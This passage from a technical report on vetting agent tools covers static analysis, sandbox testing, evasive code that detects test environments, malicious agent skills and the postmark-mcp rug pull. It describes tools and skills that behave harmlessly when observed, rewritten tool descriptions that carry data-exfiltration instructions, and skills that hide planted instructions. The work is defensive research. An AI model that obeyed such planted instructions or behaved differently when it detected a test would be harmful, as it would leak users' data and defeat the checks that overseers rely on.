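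Finally, the analyser follows the data. It marks the tool's arguments and tracks them through assignments, calls and return values until they arrive at a function with an effect. Security researchers call this taint analysis. For save_note it gives:

| Effect | Where | What data |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Write a file | Notes folder, name taken from the clock | `text`, after tidying |
| (b) Contact a host | stats.example.com, fixed in the code | The length of `text` |
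| (c) Read a file | Any path given in `attachment` | The file's contents, which go into the note |

A permission system can use this table to grant access to the fixed folder and host in advance, so it has to check only the attachment path at each call.

### All the code or only the reachable code

Reachability analysis, which follows the arrows in the call graph, leaves effect (d) out of the report, so S equals B for save_note. A simpler analyser that searched all the shipped code for functions with effects, without using the call graph, would find subprocess.run in notekit and report that a note-taking tool can run any command on the machine.

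Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the code of 2,562 MCP servers for calls to sensitive functions. They found network functions in 1,438 servers and functions for starting processes or changing system settings in 1,237. These counts may include servers whose code contains such calls but whose tools can't make them. The search also skipped third-party libraries, so it would have missed run_shell if notekit were a separate package, and it would have missed any library function that a tool does use.

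Reachability analysis must start from every point where execution can begin. Python runs notekit's top-level code as soon as save_note's file imports it, so the analyser has to treat that code as an entry point. If the same server offered a second tool that called run_shell, the server's process would need permission to run commands even though save_note doesn't need it.

Finding the entry point of an MCP tool can be difficult. Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, examined 100 Python servers and 100 written in JavaScript or its variant TypeScript. Of the Python servers, 54 declared each tool with a standard marker above its function. Only 30 of the JavaScript group used the direct equivalent, while 44 had one general function that received every call and passed it on according to the tool's name. Their analyser, MCP-BiFlow, recognises many such patterns. When they switched off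 this recognition step, the number of confirmed problems it found in a reviewed set fell from 424 to 287.

### Capslock

Capslock, which Google (2023) released for Go, uses reachability analysis. It follows calls through a package and all its dependencies until they reach sensitive functions in Go's standard library, then lists capabilities such as FILES, NETWORK and EXEC (starting other programs). Capslock's *Know what your dependencies can do* shows the result for malicious code from a 2022 attack, in which one small start-up function had six capabilities, including NETWORK and EXEC. The function sent out environment variables and ran commands from a remote machine.

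A long list of capabilities is not always a bad sign. McClintock and Dethridge report in *Bringing Capslock analysis to deps.dev* that 9% of Go packages depend on another package that uses Go's library for starting programs. They also found that fewer than 2% of version updates add a capability, so a reviewer who looks only at changes has much less to read.

According to Google's *Caveats*, Capslock can report too much because it assumes that every part of a function may run. If a function opens a file only when one of its arguments is true, Capslock reports the FILES capability for every caller, including those that always pass false.

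Capslock cannot follow some code, such as C code, programs that the package starts, and some uses of reflection, a feature that lets a program choose what to create and call while it is running. It reports these as separate capabilities, so the user can see where the analysis stopped. However, it does not report code in which two parts of a Go program may change the same variable at once, which can in rare cases cause arbitrary behaviour.

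### The Brown University design

Capslock reports its results to a person. Adam and colleagues at Brown University designed a system in which the analysis results go to the agent's own program, which uses them to decide on each call.

The analyser relies on effect annotations, which are labels on library functions, similar to the effect types in the call graph above. The labels go on functions such as "send a web request" because these have a clearer meaning than system calls, and because most tools use a few popular libraries. If a tool makes system calls directly, the analyser should either reject it or record a very broad effect.

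The analyser summarises the tool in a synopsis, a short list of which inputs influence which effects. The server sends it to the client when they connect. In the same notation, the synopsis of save_note would be:

```text
input(text)       -> effect(fs:write)
input(text)       -> effect(net:write)
input(attachment) -> effect(fs:read)
input(attachment) -> effect(fs:write)
```

The synopsis is less detailed than the table of effects. Its second line would be the same for a malicious version that sent the whole note. The synopsis also omits paths, so if the user's policy allows access only to the notes folder, the client must refuse every call to save_note, even one without an attachment.

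Adam and colleagues solve this with fine-grained sandboxes. The developer replaces each library call that has an effect with a version that takes the sandbox configuration as an extra argument and refuses anything it doesn't allow. The client sets the configuration for each call, so it can permit one folder in one call and a different folder in the next. Commands that the tool starts run on a temporary layer over the file system, and a proxy limits which internet domains they can contact.

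Developers might forget a sandbox or ignore the configuration, so the analyser makes a second pass to check that no effect happens outside a sandbox and that no instruction could modify the configuration before it reaches the sandbox. A complete system would also need remote attestation, a hardware-backed proof that the server is running the code the analyser examined.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on one MCP server for software developers, written in the language Rust. Each of their three scenarios had a harmless version and a harmful one:

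- **Settings file.** The agent saves a secret key in a project's settings file and adds instructions to the user's terminal startup file. In the harmful version, the model guesses the wrong folder for the key.
- **Private code.** The user works on an open-source project and a company's private code with the same server. In the harmful version, the file-writing tool secretly reports its use to an outside host.
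- **Publishing.** This is the earlier case of the copied settings file that ends up on GitHub. Only in the harmful version does the file contain a secret key.

The agent's messages were recorded in each case and replayed under four kinds of protection. Each cell gives the outcome of the harmless version first, then the harmful one.

| Protection | Settings file | Private code | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
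| None | Allowed, allowed | Allowed, allowed | Allowed, allowed |
| One sandbox around the server | Blocked, blocked | Allowed, allowed | Allowed, allowed |
| Static analysis alone | Blocked, blocked | Allowed, blocked | Allowed, blocked |
| Analysis with fine-grained sandboxes | Allowed, blocked | Allowed, blocked | Allowed, blocked |

The single sandbox had a fixed policy that banned writes to startup files, so it blocked the user's own request. Static analysis alone blocked all the harmful versions, but it failed on the harmless settings file because the client could not tell from the synopsis where the tool would write. Only the combination got all six cases right. In the publishing scenario, it could hide the file with the key and still publish the rest of the project.

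This shows that the design can make the right distinctions, but six recorded sessions cannot show how often it would do so in practice. The test assumed a correct policy for every prompt, which is hard to produce. Developers would also have to rewrite their tools. Rust suits the analyser because its strict types make it easier to determine what each call does. Many tool servers use Python or JavaScript, where Adam and colleagues expect an equally reliable analysis to be much harder and to reject more legitimate calls.

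### Rice's theorem

Better engineering can reduce the errors of static analysis but cannot remove them all. Consider a version of save_note that does some calculation before it contacts the statistics host:

```python
def save_note(text):
    calculate()        # may or may not ever finish
    requests.post(STATS, json={"length": len(text)})
```

The tool contacts the host only if the calculation finishes, so an analyser that always answered correctly could determine, for every calculation, whether it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result to properties of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The example shows that the same obstacle applies to effects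 such as contacting a host.

An analyser that always gives an answer must therefore be wrong about some programs. It can report every effect it cannot rule out, which produces false alarms, or only the effects it can prove, which misses real behaviour. An analyser can instead return "unknown", but the permission system must still allow or refuse the call.

Some programs are easy to analyse despite the theorem. An analyser can get the original save_note exactly right, for example. An analyser can also make both kinds of error, missing real calls and reporting false ones. For JavaScript, *Call Me Maybe* (2025) cites tests of the analyser WALA in which its call graphs contained only 62% of the real calls, and 70% of the calls they did contain were false.

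Which error is worse depends on what the reviewer does with the result. A false alarm about save_note takes a reviewer some time to check, but if the analyser wrongly reports that a function is unreachable, the reviewer has no reason to look at it again.

### Where analysers lose track

Python and JavaScript let a program treat functions as values, which it can put in a list and call later. Suppose the next version of notekit tidied text like this:

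```python
STEPS = [remove_spaces, fix_quotes, run_shell]

def tidy(text):
    for step in STEPS:
        text = step(text)
    return text
```

The tool now runs every note as a shell command, but the code contains no direct call to `run_shell`. An analyser that ignores calls it cannot resolve will report that `save_note` runs no commands. One that assumes `step` could be any function will report everything in the library, as the simple search did.

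Call graphs built from source code can miss many functions that run. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, built call graphs of two Python programs with Joern, a widely used analyser, and then ran the programs to see which functions were executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the graph reached only 11 of 134 functions. Of the 123 it did not reach, 113 ran. In Sublist3r, which searches for the subdomains of a website, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran.

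A few missing arrows caused much of the error, because each one cuts off every function beyond it. Adding four arrows to the asciinema graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. Several of the missing calls came from "with" blocks, where Python runs extra functions at the start and end without a visible call. The attachment code in save_note uses a "with" block. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose these programs because Joern's graphs of them differed from handmade ones, so the error rates do not represent Python programs in general.

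Changing "unreachable" to "unknown" wherever the graph looked incomplete corrected 62 of the 113 errors in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r. It corrected none of the five errors that concerned possible security flaws.

A tool can also run code that doesn't exist when the analyser examines it. Hou and colleagues found a server that downloads security reports from a website and passes them to `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. An analyser can flag the call to `eval`, but whoever controls the website decides what the code does.

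Shell commands present a similar problem because the analyser treats them as plain text. Another server in the same study has a tool for viewing and editing files. When the model calls the tool to view a folder, the tool inserts the path into a shell command and runs it. The code checks only that the path starts from the top of the file system, so a caller can add a second command to it. Of the 118 vulnerabilities that Hou and colleagues confirmed in real servers, 111 let an attacker run code.

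Sometimes the harmful code is outside the source being analysed. *MalTotal* (2026), a malware detector that uses a language model to read code, missed packages that were harmless themselves but depended on a malicious one. The paper also describes a package that started Windows' command program to run a separate script containing the attack. An analyser should therefore examine the version of each library that the tool will use, as well as any scripts that come with the tool.

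If a tool's source is closed, as it is for most remote servers, there may be no code to read. Compiled programs on the user's own machine can sometimes still be analyzed. The Java version of Capslock, for example, works on compiled code without the source.

### A comparison on nine vulnerable servers

The mcp-sec-audit program, which fills tool arguments with hostile values in a container, also has a static part. Huang and colleagues wrote rules that link keywords and text patterns to capabilities, so `subprocess.run`, for example, indicates command execution. The static part took under two seconds to find all three capabilities planted in a small malicious tool written for the test. They then tried it on the nine deliberately vulnerable servers, all of which the mock runs had flagged.

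| Language | Servers | Flagged by static part | Flagged by running the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| JavaScript | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The static part supports only Python code and tool descriptions, so it missed every JavaScript server. The program still gave all seven of them a risk score of zero, which is dangerous because it makes them look safer than the two servers it could read. A permission system needs to record "not analysed" separately from "nothing found".

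The result is not evidence that static analysis in general does badly on JavaScript. The static part of mcp-sec-audit has no call graph and does not track data flow, and any program that could not read the language would have had the same result. MCP-BiFlow, which supports JavaScript, found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers, including 21 of the 23 in JavaScript or TypeScript.

Among the general-purpose analysers, CodeQL found 1 of the 32, Semgrep 8 and Snyk Code 10. Hou and colleagues attribute this partly to the analysers not recognising how MCP tools receive their arguments, so an analyser needs more than support for the language a tool is written in.

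Like the test on the nine servers, this one did not measure false alarms, because all 32 cases were real vulnerabilities. When Hou and colleagues ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 real repositories, it produced 549 groups of warnings, and reviewers rejected 216 of them in the first round of manual review. In 122 of those, the caller did not control the address the tool contacted.

### Language models as code readers

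A language model can read code in many languages without a list of functions or a description of how MCP servers work. DCIChecker, for example, uses one to compare a tool's code with its description. A language model can also recognise an operation that no rule covers, such as a call through an unfamiliar company's library.

Guo and colleagues compared how well both approaches identified malware among 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless npm packages. This is harder in one respect than listing capabilities, because the detectors also had to judge a package's purpose. The same function can start a build script or give an attacker control of the machine.

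| Detector | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Flags any use of 56 sensitive functions | 50.41% | 98.69% |
| GENIE | Requires strict patterns of data flow | 99.76% | 46.14% |
| GuardDog | Rules combined with taint analysis | 96.99% | 89.92% |
| SocketAI | Language model judges the code alone | 98.21% | 44.41% |
| IntelGuard | Language model compares the code with known malware | 98.24% | 93.82% |

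The first two rows show the trade-off between false alarms and misses. SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the 49-point difference in recall comes from how they used it. SocketAI read at most 20 files per package and prompted the model to challenge its own findings, while IntelGuard gave it examples of known attacks. SocketAI took 146 seconds per package, compared with 2.6 for GuardDog.

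Rule-based analysis can also help a model focus on the relevant code. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, built SkillScope to check whether agent skills do things their descriptions leave out. It uses keyword rules to find sensitive operations, links them in a graph of the data and control flow between them, and gives GPT-5 the graph along with the description. In a sample of 300 skills with 38 real mismatches, SkillScope missed 2. When GPT-5 received the raw code instead, it missed 8, mostly cases where the problem lay in how two operations were connected.

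SkillScope missed 15 mismatches across the 4,556 skills in the study, and 14 of these involved operations that the keyword rules did not match. One kind was a skill sending a secret key to an AI company through the company's own library instead of a standard web request.

Stronger models than these now exist and probably have higher recall, but high recall on a test set doesn't guarantee a correct result on the next tool. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons found frequent false alarms and answers that varied from run to run. The supplier also writes the text that the model reads, and can include comments meant to mislead it. Adam and colleagues therefore want the analysis to be deterministic and to avoid models, so that its conclusions follow from fixed rules that others can check.

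MCP-BiFlow combines fixed rules with a model. The rules build the call graph and follow the data, and the model handles only narrow questions that the rules leave open, such as whether a caller still controls a value after the code has checked it. When the model was not used to identify caller-controlled values, confirmed problems in the reviewed set fell from 424 to 324. The model's errors can still hide a real problem, but only at the points where the analysis uses the model, and a reviewer can recheck those points.

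## Code that behaves differently under test

Traces and mock runs are useful only if a tool does the same thing on the user's machine as it did in the test. A hostile supplier can prevent this by writing evasive code, which behaves harmlessly when someone is examining it and differently when nobody is. For example, a version of save_note could send only the length of a note during a mock run, and the full text once a real user has installed it. Some malware for personal computers also does this. *Evasive Windows Malware* (2020) uses the term "evasive" for malware that detects analysis environments or security tools.

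### Other reasons for a difference

Honest tools also behave differently in tests and in use, and a supplier can change a tool after the test.

| Cause | Example with save_note | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest code that rarely runs | The tool reads a file only if the call includes an attachment | The condition belongs to a feature of the tool, and a tester who meets it sees the behaviour every time |
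| Failure in the sandbox | The sandbox blocks the network, so the tool stops before it reads the attachment | The tool reports an error and works once the tester repairs the environment |
| Later change | A new version sends more data | The files differ from the ones the tester ran |
| Evasive code | The tool sends the full text only if it finds no sign of a test | The condition has nothing to do with the tool's task |

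A clean record from one run looks the same in all four cases. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) run agent skills in a sandbox to look for malicious intent. They treat a missing library as a limit of the test, not a sign of malice, and say that a run without malicious actions is not enough to call a skill harmless.

A difference between two runs does not prove evasion either. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues) studied 7.6 million recorded runs of Windows programs on 5.4 million users' computers. The number of actions a program took, such as creating a file, varied six times as much between computers for malware as for harmless programs. Some of this variation had nothing to do with hiding. A worm called Ramnit, for instance, behaved differently on computers with a particular security flaw because it could exploit the flaw.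 A program for pirating Windows usually created four files, but in six of its 62 runs it failed to run properly and created only two.

### What the behaviour can depend on

Evasive code needs a condition that is false during the test and true in use. It may check for signs of an artificial environment, such as a simulated computer or one that nobody seems to have used. It may wait for a date or for some time to pass, or act only for a particular user, organisation or input. The condition can also lie outside the tool, if the tool gets its instructions from its supplier's server.

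*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a study of malicious agent skills, ran suspicious skills for 60 seconds each, with fake credentials as bait. According to the paper, this misses delayed attacks, attacks that run only on working systems, and attacks that need a user to act. The runs left 4,130 suspicious skills unconfirmed, and an unknown number of them may be dormant threats.

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) shows how much sandbox evidence can mislead. Detectors trained on sandbox recordings recognised 63.2% of the malware in other sandbox recordings, but only 16.7% in recordings from users' computers. Detectors trained on recordings from users' computers recognised 49.5% of the malware on users' computers. The comparison accounts for the different mix of programs in the two settings. Evasion explains only part of the gap, because some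 malware does nothing unless the computer has a specific weakness.

### The argument that testing cannot clear a hostile tool

The case against relying on tests has three premises:

1. The tool can observe something that differs between the tests and real use.
2. The tool's code can make its behaviour depend on that difference.
3. Testers can run only finitely many tests, so some condition remains untried.

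If all three hold, a tool can pass every test and still do harm in use. A clean result therefore cannot show that a tool from a hostile supplier is safe.

The first premise would fail if a test were indistinguishable from real use. *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* (Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues, 2010) explains why this is hard to achieve. Many sandboxes run on a virtual machine, a computer simulated by software. The virtual machine would have to match a real computer's processor, operating system and speed exactly, but simulation takes extra time. Simulation also leaves many traces in the operating system. The brand name of one virtual machine appeared over 300 times in the settings database of a typical Windows installation running on it.

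Running the test on a real computer removes those traces, but the test still uses invented notes and fake accounts. It also happens earlier than real use, and although the tester can set the clock forward, a tool with a network connection can get the correct time from elsewhere.

Tests can cover all of a tool's behavior if the tool can observe almost nothing. For example, a tool might receive one true-or-false argument and have no access to a clock, files, the network or memory of earlier calls. If its result depends only on the argument, two calls, one for each value, test it completely. Few useful tools are this simple, but restricting what a tool can observe also limits what it can use to decide when to behave differently.

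The second premise holds for nearly every program, since any ordinary programming language has conditions. Even the honest save_note checks whether there is an attachment. Static source analysis can help because it also covers branches that have never run. If an analysis covers every possible behavior of a tool and finds no way for it to open a network connection, the tool cannot open one, whatever the date or user. For most real tools, however, the analysis will be incomplete or the source unavailable.

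The third premise follows from the number of possible inputs. There are about 141 trillion possible notes of just ten lowercase letters, and a tester who tried a million of them every second would need about four and a half years. However, a tester can examine the program's branches instead, and there are far fewer of those than possible notes. The third premise is therefore the easiest to attack, and a method described below does so.

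Testing is still useful despite this argument. If a tool steals a canary in a mock run, the tester has caught it, whatever its other branches do. Many malicious programs also make no attempt to hide. Balzarotti and colleagues reported that less than 1% of the malware in their own collection ran known checks for their system, or used a packaging method known to detect it or fail on it. In another study they cite, about 4% of the malware behaved differently in a virtual machine. Both figures are old, and the first covers only methods researchers already knew about. Users still need protection against harm that testing misses, such as a limit that a sandbox enforces during real use.

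### Why more runs do not help

The earlier formula for the chance that n runs all miss a behaviour, (1 − p)^n, gives no comfort against an attacker. The p in it describes runs like the tests, and the attacker chooses the condition so that tests don't meet it:

```text
in tests:      p = 0,  so P(miss) = (1 − 0)^n = 1 for every n
in real use:   the harm may occur in every run
```

If a tool behaves differently under test, three million clean runs would be no better evidence of its safety than three hundred. We can infer that behavior rare in test runs is also rare in real use only if the test runs resemble real use, and the attacker has ensured that they don't.

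A tester can sometimes expose such code by varying the test conditions unpredictably. Suppose the harm occurs for only one of N equally plausible users, and the tester imitates n different ones at random. The chance of finding the harm is then n/N. With 300 imitated users out of a million, this is 0.03%. If the attacker wants to harm a tenth of all users, the chance that none of 300 randomly chosen users triggers the harm is practically zero. An attack on one company is therefore much harder to find than an attack on everyone, provided that the tester imitates users well. This approach fails if the harm depends on whether the tool is being tested, because that condition is the same for all 300 imitated users.

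### How real a test environment can look

Testers can respond by making the environment more realistic. Sandbox developers have done this for years, first by hiding traces of virtual machines, then by reducing timing differences, and later by adding signs of past use such as browsing history. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) examines a newer difference, which is that many real computers now have AI software and sandboxes usually don't.

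Sui and colleagues collected 450 traces that AI software leaves behind, drawn from 284 open-source AI projects: folders, environment variables, network ports and software packages. Small programs without administrator rights then looked for these traces on seven sandbox backends and on three reference hosts, which were Windows computers with AI software. They also ran 269 older checks for virtual machines. These were positive in 1.9% to 7.6% of cases in the sandboxes and in 9.1% on average on the real computers, so they were of little use for telling the two apart. Twelve of the AI traces appeared on the reference hosts and in none of the sandboxes.

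To confirm the cause, researchers installed AI software on a clean computer in 214 steps. With a longer list of about 4,100 checks, they found 0.6% of the traces at the start and 17.8% at the end, while the older checks stayed between 5.1% and 5.5% throughout.

They then tried to fake the traces on a clean computer. When they imitated every missing item, about 40% of the checks succeeded, more than after the real installation. But simple follow-up checks of whether five of the items were complete and working exposed four as fakes. The fifth was left over from a real installation. Sui and colleagues conclude that making a convincing imitation takes more effort than detecting a shallow one, because it requires working software that someone keeps up to date.

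The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Sui and colleagues' most elaborate imitation took only about three minutes to set up, but they did not measure the effort of maintaining it. The three reference hosts had identical hardware, all the tests were on Windows, and the results are a snapshot from February 2026. The researchers do not claim that real malware uses these checks.

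The study matters more for agent tools than for other software. One limitation listed in the study is that many real computers have no AI software and would look like sandboxes. But anyone who uses an agent's tool has an agent, so a test environment without one is unusual. Testers can also fix this more easily than with other software, by installing a real agent and calling the tool through it, which leaves much less to fake.

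Testing on several machines instead of one also helps. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that the file names recorded on three computers covered, on average, 90% of a malicious program's runs, and that more than four runs added little. However, every program in their data had run on at least ten computers, so the finding does not extend to code aimed at a single victim.

### Running the tool in two places

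Instead of hiding the test environment, a tester can run the tool both there and on a reference system without the analysis software, and look for differences. But two runs can differ for ordinary reasons. For example, each run of save_note creates a file with a new name.

Balzarotti and colleagues solved this by giving both runs the same inputs. Their system first runs the program on the reference system and records its system calls and the results the operating system returns. It then runs the program in the analysis environment and supplies the recorded results when the program requests the time, a file or network data. It passes requests for memory and similar services to the real operating system, since replaying recorded results for these would crash the program. It tolerates small, brief differences in the order of calls and reports a deviation when too many calls are missing or new.

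With this method, a program that looks for suspicious files receives the reference system's answers, so it finds nothing and carries on as it would on that system. A program that measures the processor's behaviour or speed still gets a different result in the analysis environment, and its later system calls reveal the difference.

| Programs | Same inputs in both runs | Programs that deviated |
|---|---|---|
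| One malicious program in six versions, each with a different check for virtual machines | Yes | 6 of 6 |
| Malicious programs without known checks | No | 5 of 10 |
| The same ten programs | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| Malicious programs packaged by methods that detect the analysis system or fail on it | Yes | 10 of 10 |

The second and third rows show that, without recorded inputs, half of the programs that had no checks would have looked evasive. The last row includes packaging methods that fail on the analysis system, so a deviation may also mean that the program broke. Balzarotti and colleagues accept this because they use a deviation as a reason for slower, more thorough analysis.

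A program can defeat the comparison by recognising both systems or by waiting until the recording is over. The comparison also misses behaviour that depends on a condition that is false on both systems. If a tool acts only for one company's employees and neither system belongs to that company, neither run will show the behaviour. The prototype supported only single-process programs on Windows XP. A modern version for agent tools would have to trace the other programs that a tool starts.

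### Forcing the branches that did not run

*Exploring Multiple Execution Paths for Malware Analysis* (Moser, Kruegel and Kirda, 2007) describes a system that makes a program run code it would otherwise skip because a condition is false. The system marks data that the program reads from files, the network, the clock and similar sources, and tracks that data through memory. When a decision depends on marked data, the system saves a snapshot of the program and lets it continue. Later, the system returns to the snapshot, changes the data so that the decision goes the other way, and resumes the program.

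Suppose a similar system tested save_note and also marked the arguments of the call. The tester saves a short note without an attachment. At the line `if attachment:`, the system takes a snapshot, and the tool finishes as usual. The system then restores the snapshot, gives the attachment argument some invented text and continues. The tool tries to open a file with that name and fails because no such file exists. The tester has still learned that the tool reads a file when the argument is present, without having to think of supplying an attachment.

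Moser and colleagues tried the system on 308 malicious programs that an antivirus company had collected. Of these, 229 read at least one of the marked sources, and 172 made a decision that depended on what they had read. For 151 programs, almost half, the system ran over 10% more code than a single ordinary run did. For 43 of them, it ran more than three times as much. One worm attacked a website only on certain dates, and the system found both the attack and the dates.

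The results show that a single run often misses a large part of what malware can do, but running more code does not always reveal more harmful behaviour. Many programs check whether another copy of themselves is already running, and forcing that branch shows only that the program then stops.

One limit of the method is the number of paths. Each independent decision can double it, so 30 in a row can produce over a billion. Moser and colleagues limited each program to 100 seconds, after which 42% still had unexplored paths.

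Another limit is that when the system changes a value, it must also change everything the program has calculated from it, and some calculations are impractical to reverse. If the system forces the branch anyway, the program enters a state that no real input can produce, and what it does there might lie outside B, the set of things the tool can really do. A tester should therefore record the effects of such a path as a warning, not as observed behaviour.

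Forcing a branch also reveals only code that is already in the program. It misses harmful code that the tool downloads from its supplier after the condition becomes true, and any decision made on the supplier's server.

### Treating a check as evidence

A tool that checks for signs of a test is suspicious even if its harmful code never runs, because an ordinary tool, such as one for taking notes, has no obvious reason to check whether it is running in a sandbox. Moser and colleagues suggest raising a warning when a program contains many decisions that their system cannot reverse, or when the number of paths suddenly rises sharply. Truong-Le and colleagues put techniques for resisting analysis in their highest severity class, since harmless software rarely uses them, and let a single such finding weigh heavily in the final verdict.

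Such checks are hard to recognise. The programs that Sui and colleagues wrote only checked whether files, environment variables and local services existed. Ordinary applications do the same when they start, and a tool that calls an AI company's service has a good reason to look for the user's key. Sui and colleagues expect that detecting these checks by behaviour would cause many false alarms, but they did not measure the rate. A check is therefore more suspicious when it is unrelated to the tool's task and its result decides whether the tool sends data or runs a command. Establishing that usually requires the source code.

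A tester should also record whether the suspicious part of the code ran at all, because a harmless test run is evidence in the tool's favour only if it did. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined 66,157 agent skills and picked out 2,473 suspicious ones by analysing their text and code. People then made the final decisions, with test runs as supporting evidence, and confirmed 627 skills as malicious.

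### SkillDetonate

In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that superficial changes can get a malicious agent skill past scanners that check its files. Their tool, SkillDetonate, therefore has a real agent use the skill in a sandbox and checks what the skill does.

When a program or the agent opens a sensitive file, SkillDetonate returns a unique marker, like a canary, in place of the contents. If the language model later produces text that includes the marker, the text must have drawn on the file. SkillDetonate also uses system calls to track which files each process reads and what it writes afterwards. Like Isolate, it assumes that a process may copy anything it has read into anything it writes, so encrypting the data doesn't hide the connection. Within a single program, SkillDetonate tracks individual values.

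SkillDetonate reports a skill as malicious if it breaks either of two rules. The first is that sensitive data must not go to a host outside an approved list. The second is that the skill must write only to approved folders and must not install or run programs from untrusted sources.

A skill can create new instructions while it runs, and a test that used only the original files would miss them. SkillDetonate watches the skill's folder for new instruction files and gives them to the agent to carry out in the same session.

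Ji and colleagues tested this on SkillJect, a benchmark of malicious skills, using the original skills and two disguised versions of them. They also tested it with each of the two main mechanisms removed in turn.

| Version | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without tracking of sensitive data | 95.8% | 16.0% |
| Without running newly created instructions | 74.7% | 0.7% |

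Tracking where data goes mainly prevents false alarms, because many harmless skills open a sensitive file or use the network without sending the file anywhere. Running the instructions that a skill creates mainly affects detection of skills that create them. Without that step, the detection rate for one disguised form fell from 95.3% to 30.0%. SkillDetonate took about two and a half minutes per skill, which is acceptable for a check before installation.

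It detected 87.3% of real malicious skills, averaged over the same three forms. This figure covers 622 of the 703 skills in the collection. Ji and colleagues left out the other 81 because one Linux sandbox could not reproduce their harmful effect. If those counted as misses, the rate would be about 77%. The team reports false alarms only for harmless skills from the benchmark, so the false-alarm rate on real harmless skills is unknown.

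Most misses occurred because the agent read a harmful instruction and did not follow it. That is good behaviour in an agent but makes it a poor tester, since another user's agent might obey. In other cases, the skill needed a working server, a key or an account that the sandbox didn't have. A few skills ran beyond the 15-minute limit.

These results provide little evidence about evasive code in the strict sense, because the disguises change how a skill looks while the harmful behaviour still occurs when the agent uses it. Ji and colleagues did not measure detection of skills that detect a sandbox and suppress their harmful behaviour there. They expect such skills to be harder to handle than ordinary evasive programs, because a skill's text can also influence the agent running the test. They suggest more varied and realistic sandboxes, repeated runs with different requests to the agent, and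 an agent trained to follow every branch of a skill's instructions. They add that no test is guaranteed to reveal every behaviour an attacker has hidden behind a condition.

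## Tools that change after the check or run elsewhere

A profile describes one version of a tool running on one computer. It may no longer apply if the supplier changes the code or the tool runs on another computer with different libraries and settings. An update can add harmful code that was not in the tool when the tester examined it, unlike evasive code, which was already there.

### The postmark-mcp case

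Postmark is a service that companies use to send e-mail. In September 2025 an MCP server called postmark-mcp, which let agents send mail through Postmark, appeared on npm. Postmark had not published its own MCP server there and had nothing to do with the package. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the package's author had copied Postmark's code from GitHub. The tool worked as expected up to version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the author blind copies of outgoing e-mails.

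Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. By these dates, all the clean versions came out within about two days, though Koi's account suggests the package was clean for a long period. A long list of earlier versions is therefore weak evidence that a supplier is trustworthy.

The package was gone from npm by 25 September. Koi reports that its author deleted it after Koi got in touch, but installed copies kept forwarding mail. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 total downloads. Koi's much less certain estimate is that 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails a day, which assumes that a fifth of about 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

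No check of the earlier versions could have found a line that did not exist yet. A check of version 1.0.16 would have given these results:

| Evidence | Result for version 1.0.16 |
|---|---|
| Declaration | No change, because the tool's definition contained only a name and a list of arguments |
| System-call trace | An encrypted connection to Postmark, as before |
| Mock run | An extra recipient in the request to a fake Postmark server |
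| Source analysis | A fixed e-mail address in the code, if the analysis covers recipients |

The trace contains no new host because Postmark's own servers delivered the copies. Snyk advised users to block the author's domain on their networks, but this would not have stopped the copies. An analyser that lists only broad capabilities, such as network access, would have given the same result for both versions.

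A mock run would have caught the change if the tester had set it up well. In the code that Snyk published, the server stops at start-up unless it has an access key and gets an answer from Postmark, so the fake Postmark server has to answer it. The extra line is in the sendEmail tool and not in sendEmailWithTemplate, so the tester has to call sendEmail. A canary in the message text would reach Postmark in both versions, and the reply to the model never mentions the extra recipient, so the tester has to check who receives the message.

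### Tool lists that change during a connection

The Model Context Protocol also allows a connected server to change its tools over time, without the user installing anything. In an example for the official Python developer kit, calling one tool adds another, sprint_report, and the server notifies its clients.

The notification signals only that the list has changed. To find out what changed, the client has to request the list again and compare it with a saved copy, because tool definitions have no version or hash field. Servers should send these notifications but don't have to, and Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) specifies that clients receive them only if they subscribe. Since July 2026, each list has come with a period during which the client may treat it as fresh. This period is five minutes in the standard's example, so a client that relies on its saved list may miss a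 change for that long.

A new tool may be a new feature, but an attacker can use the same mechanism after a user has approved a server. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) calls this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives an example in which a security team approves a server with a file-reading tool. Weeks later, an attacker rewrites the tool's description to include instructions for sending data out. The model reads the new description as soon as the client fetches the tool list. A client can prevent this by saving the definitions the user approved and asking again if any of them change.

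### Pinning a version or a hash

Pinning a tool means accepting only the version that somebody has checked. A version number doesn't reliably identify that version, because the supplier chooses the number. In version 1.0.18 of postmark-mcp, for example, the package's information file listed version 1.0.14, and the server reported version 1.0.0 to clients.

A hash is more reliable. It is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. A client that had stored the hash of version 1.0.15 would have refused version 1.0.16 until somebody checked it.

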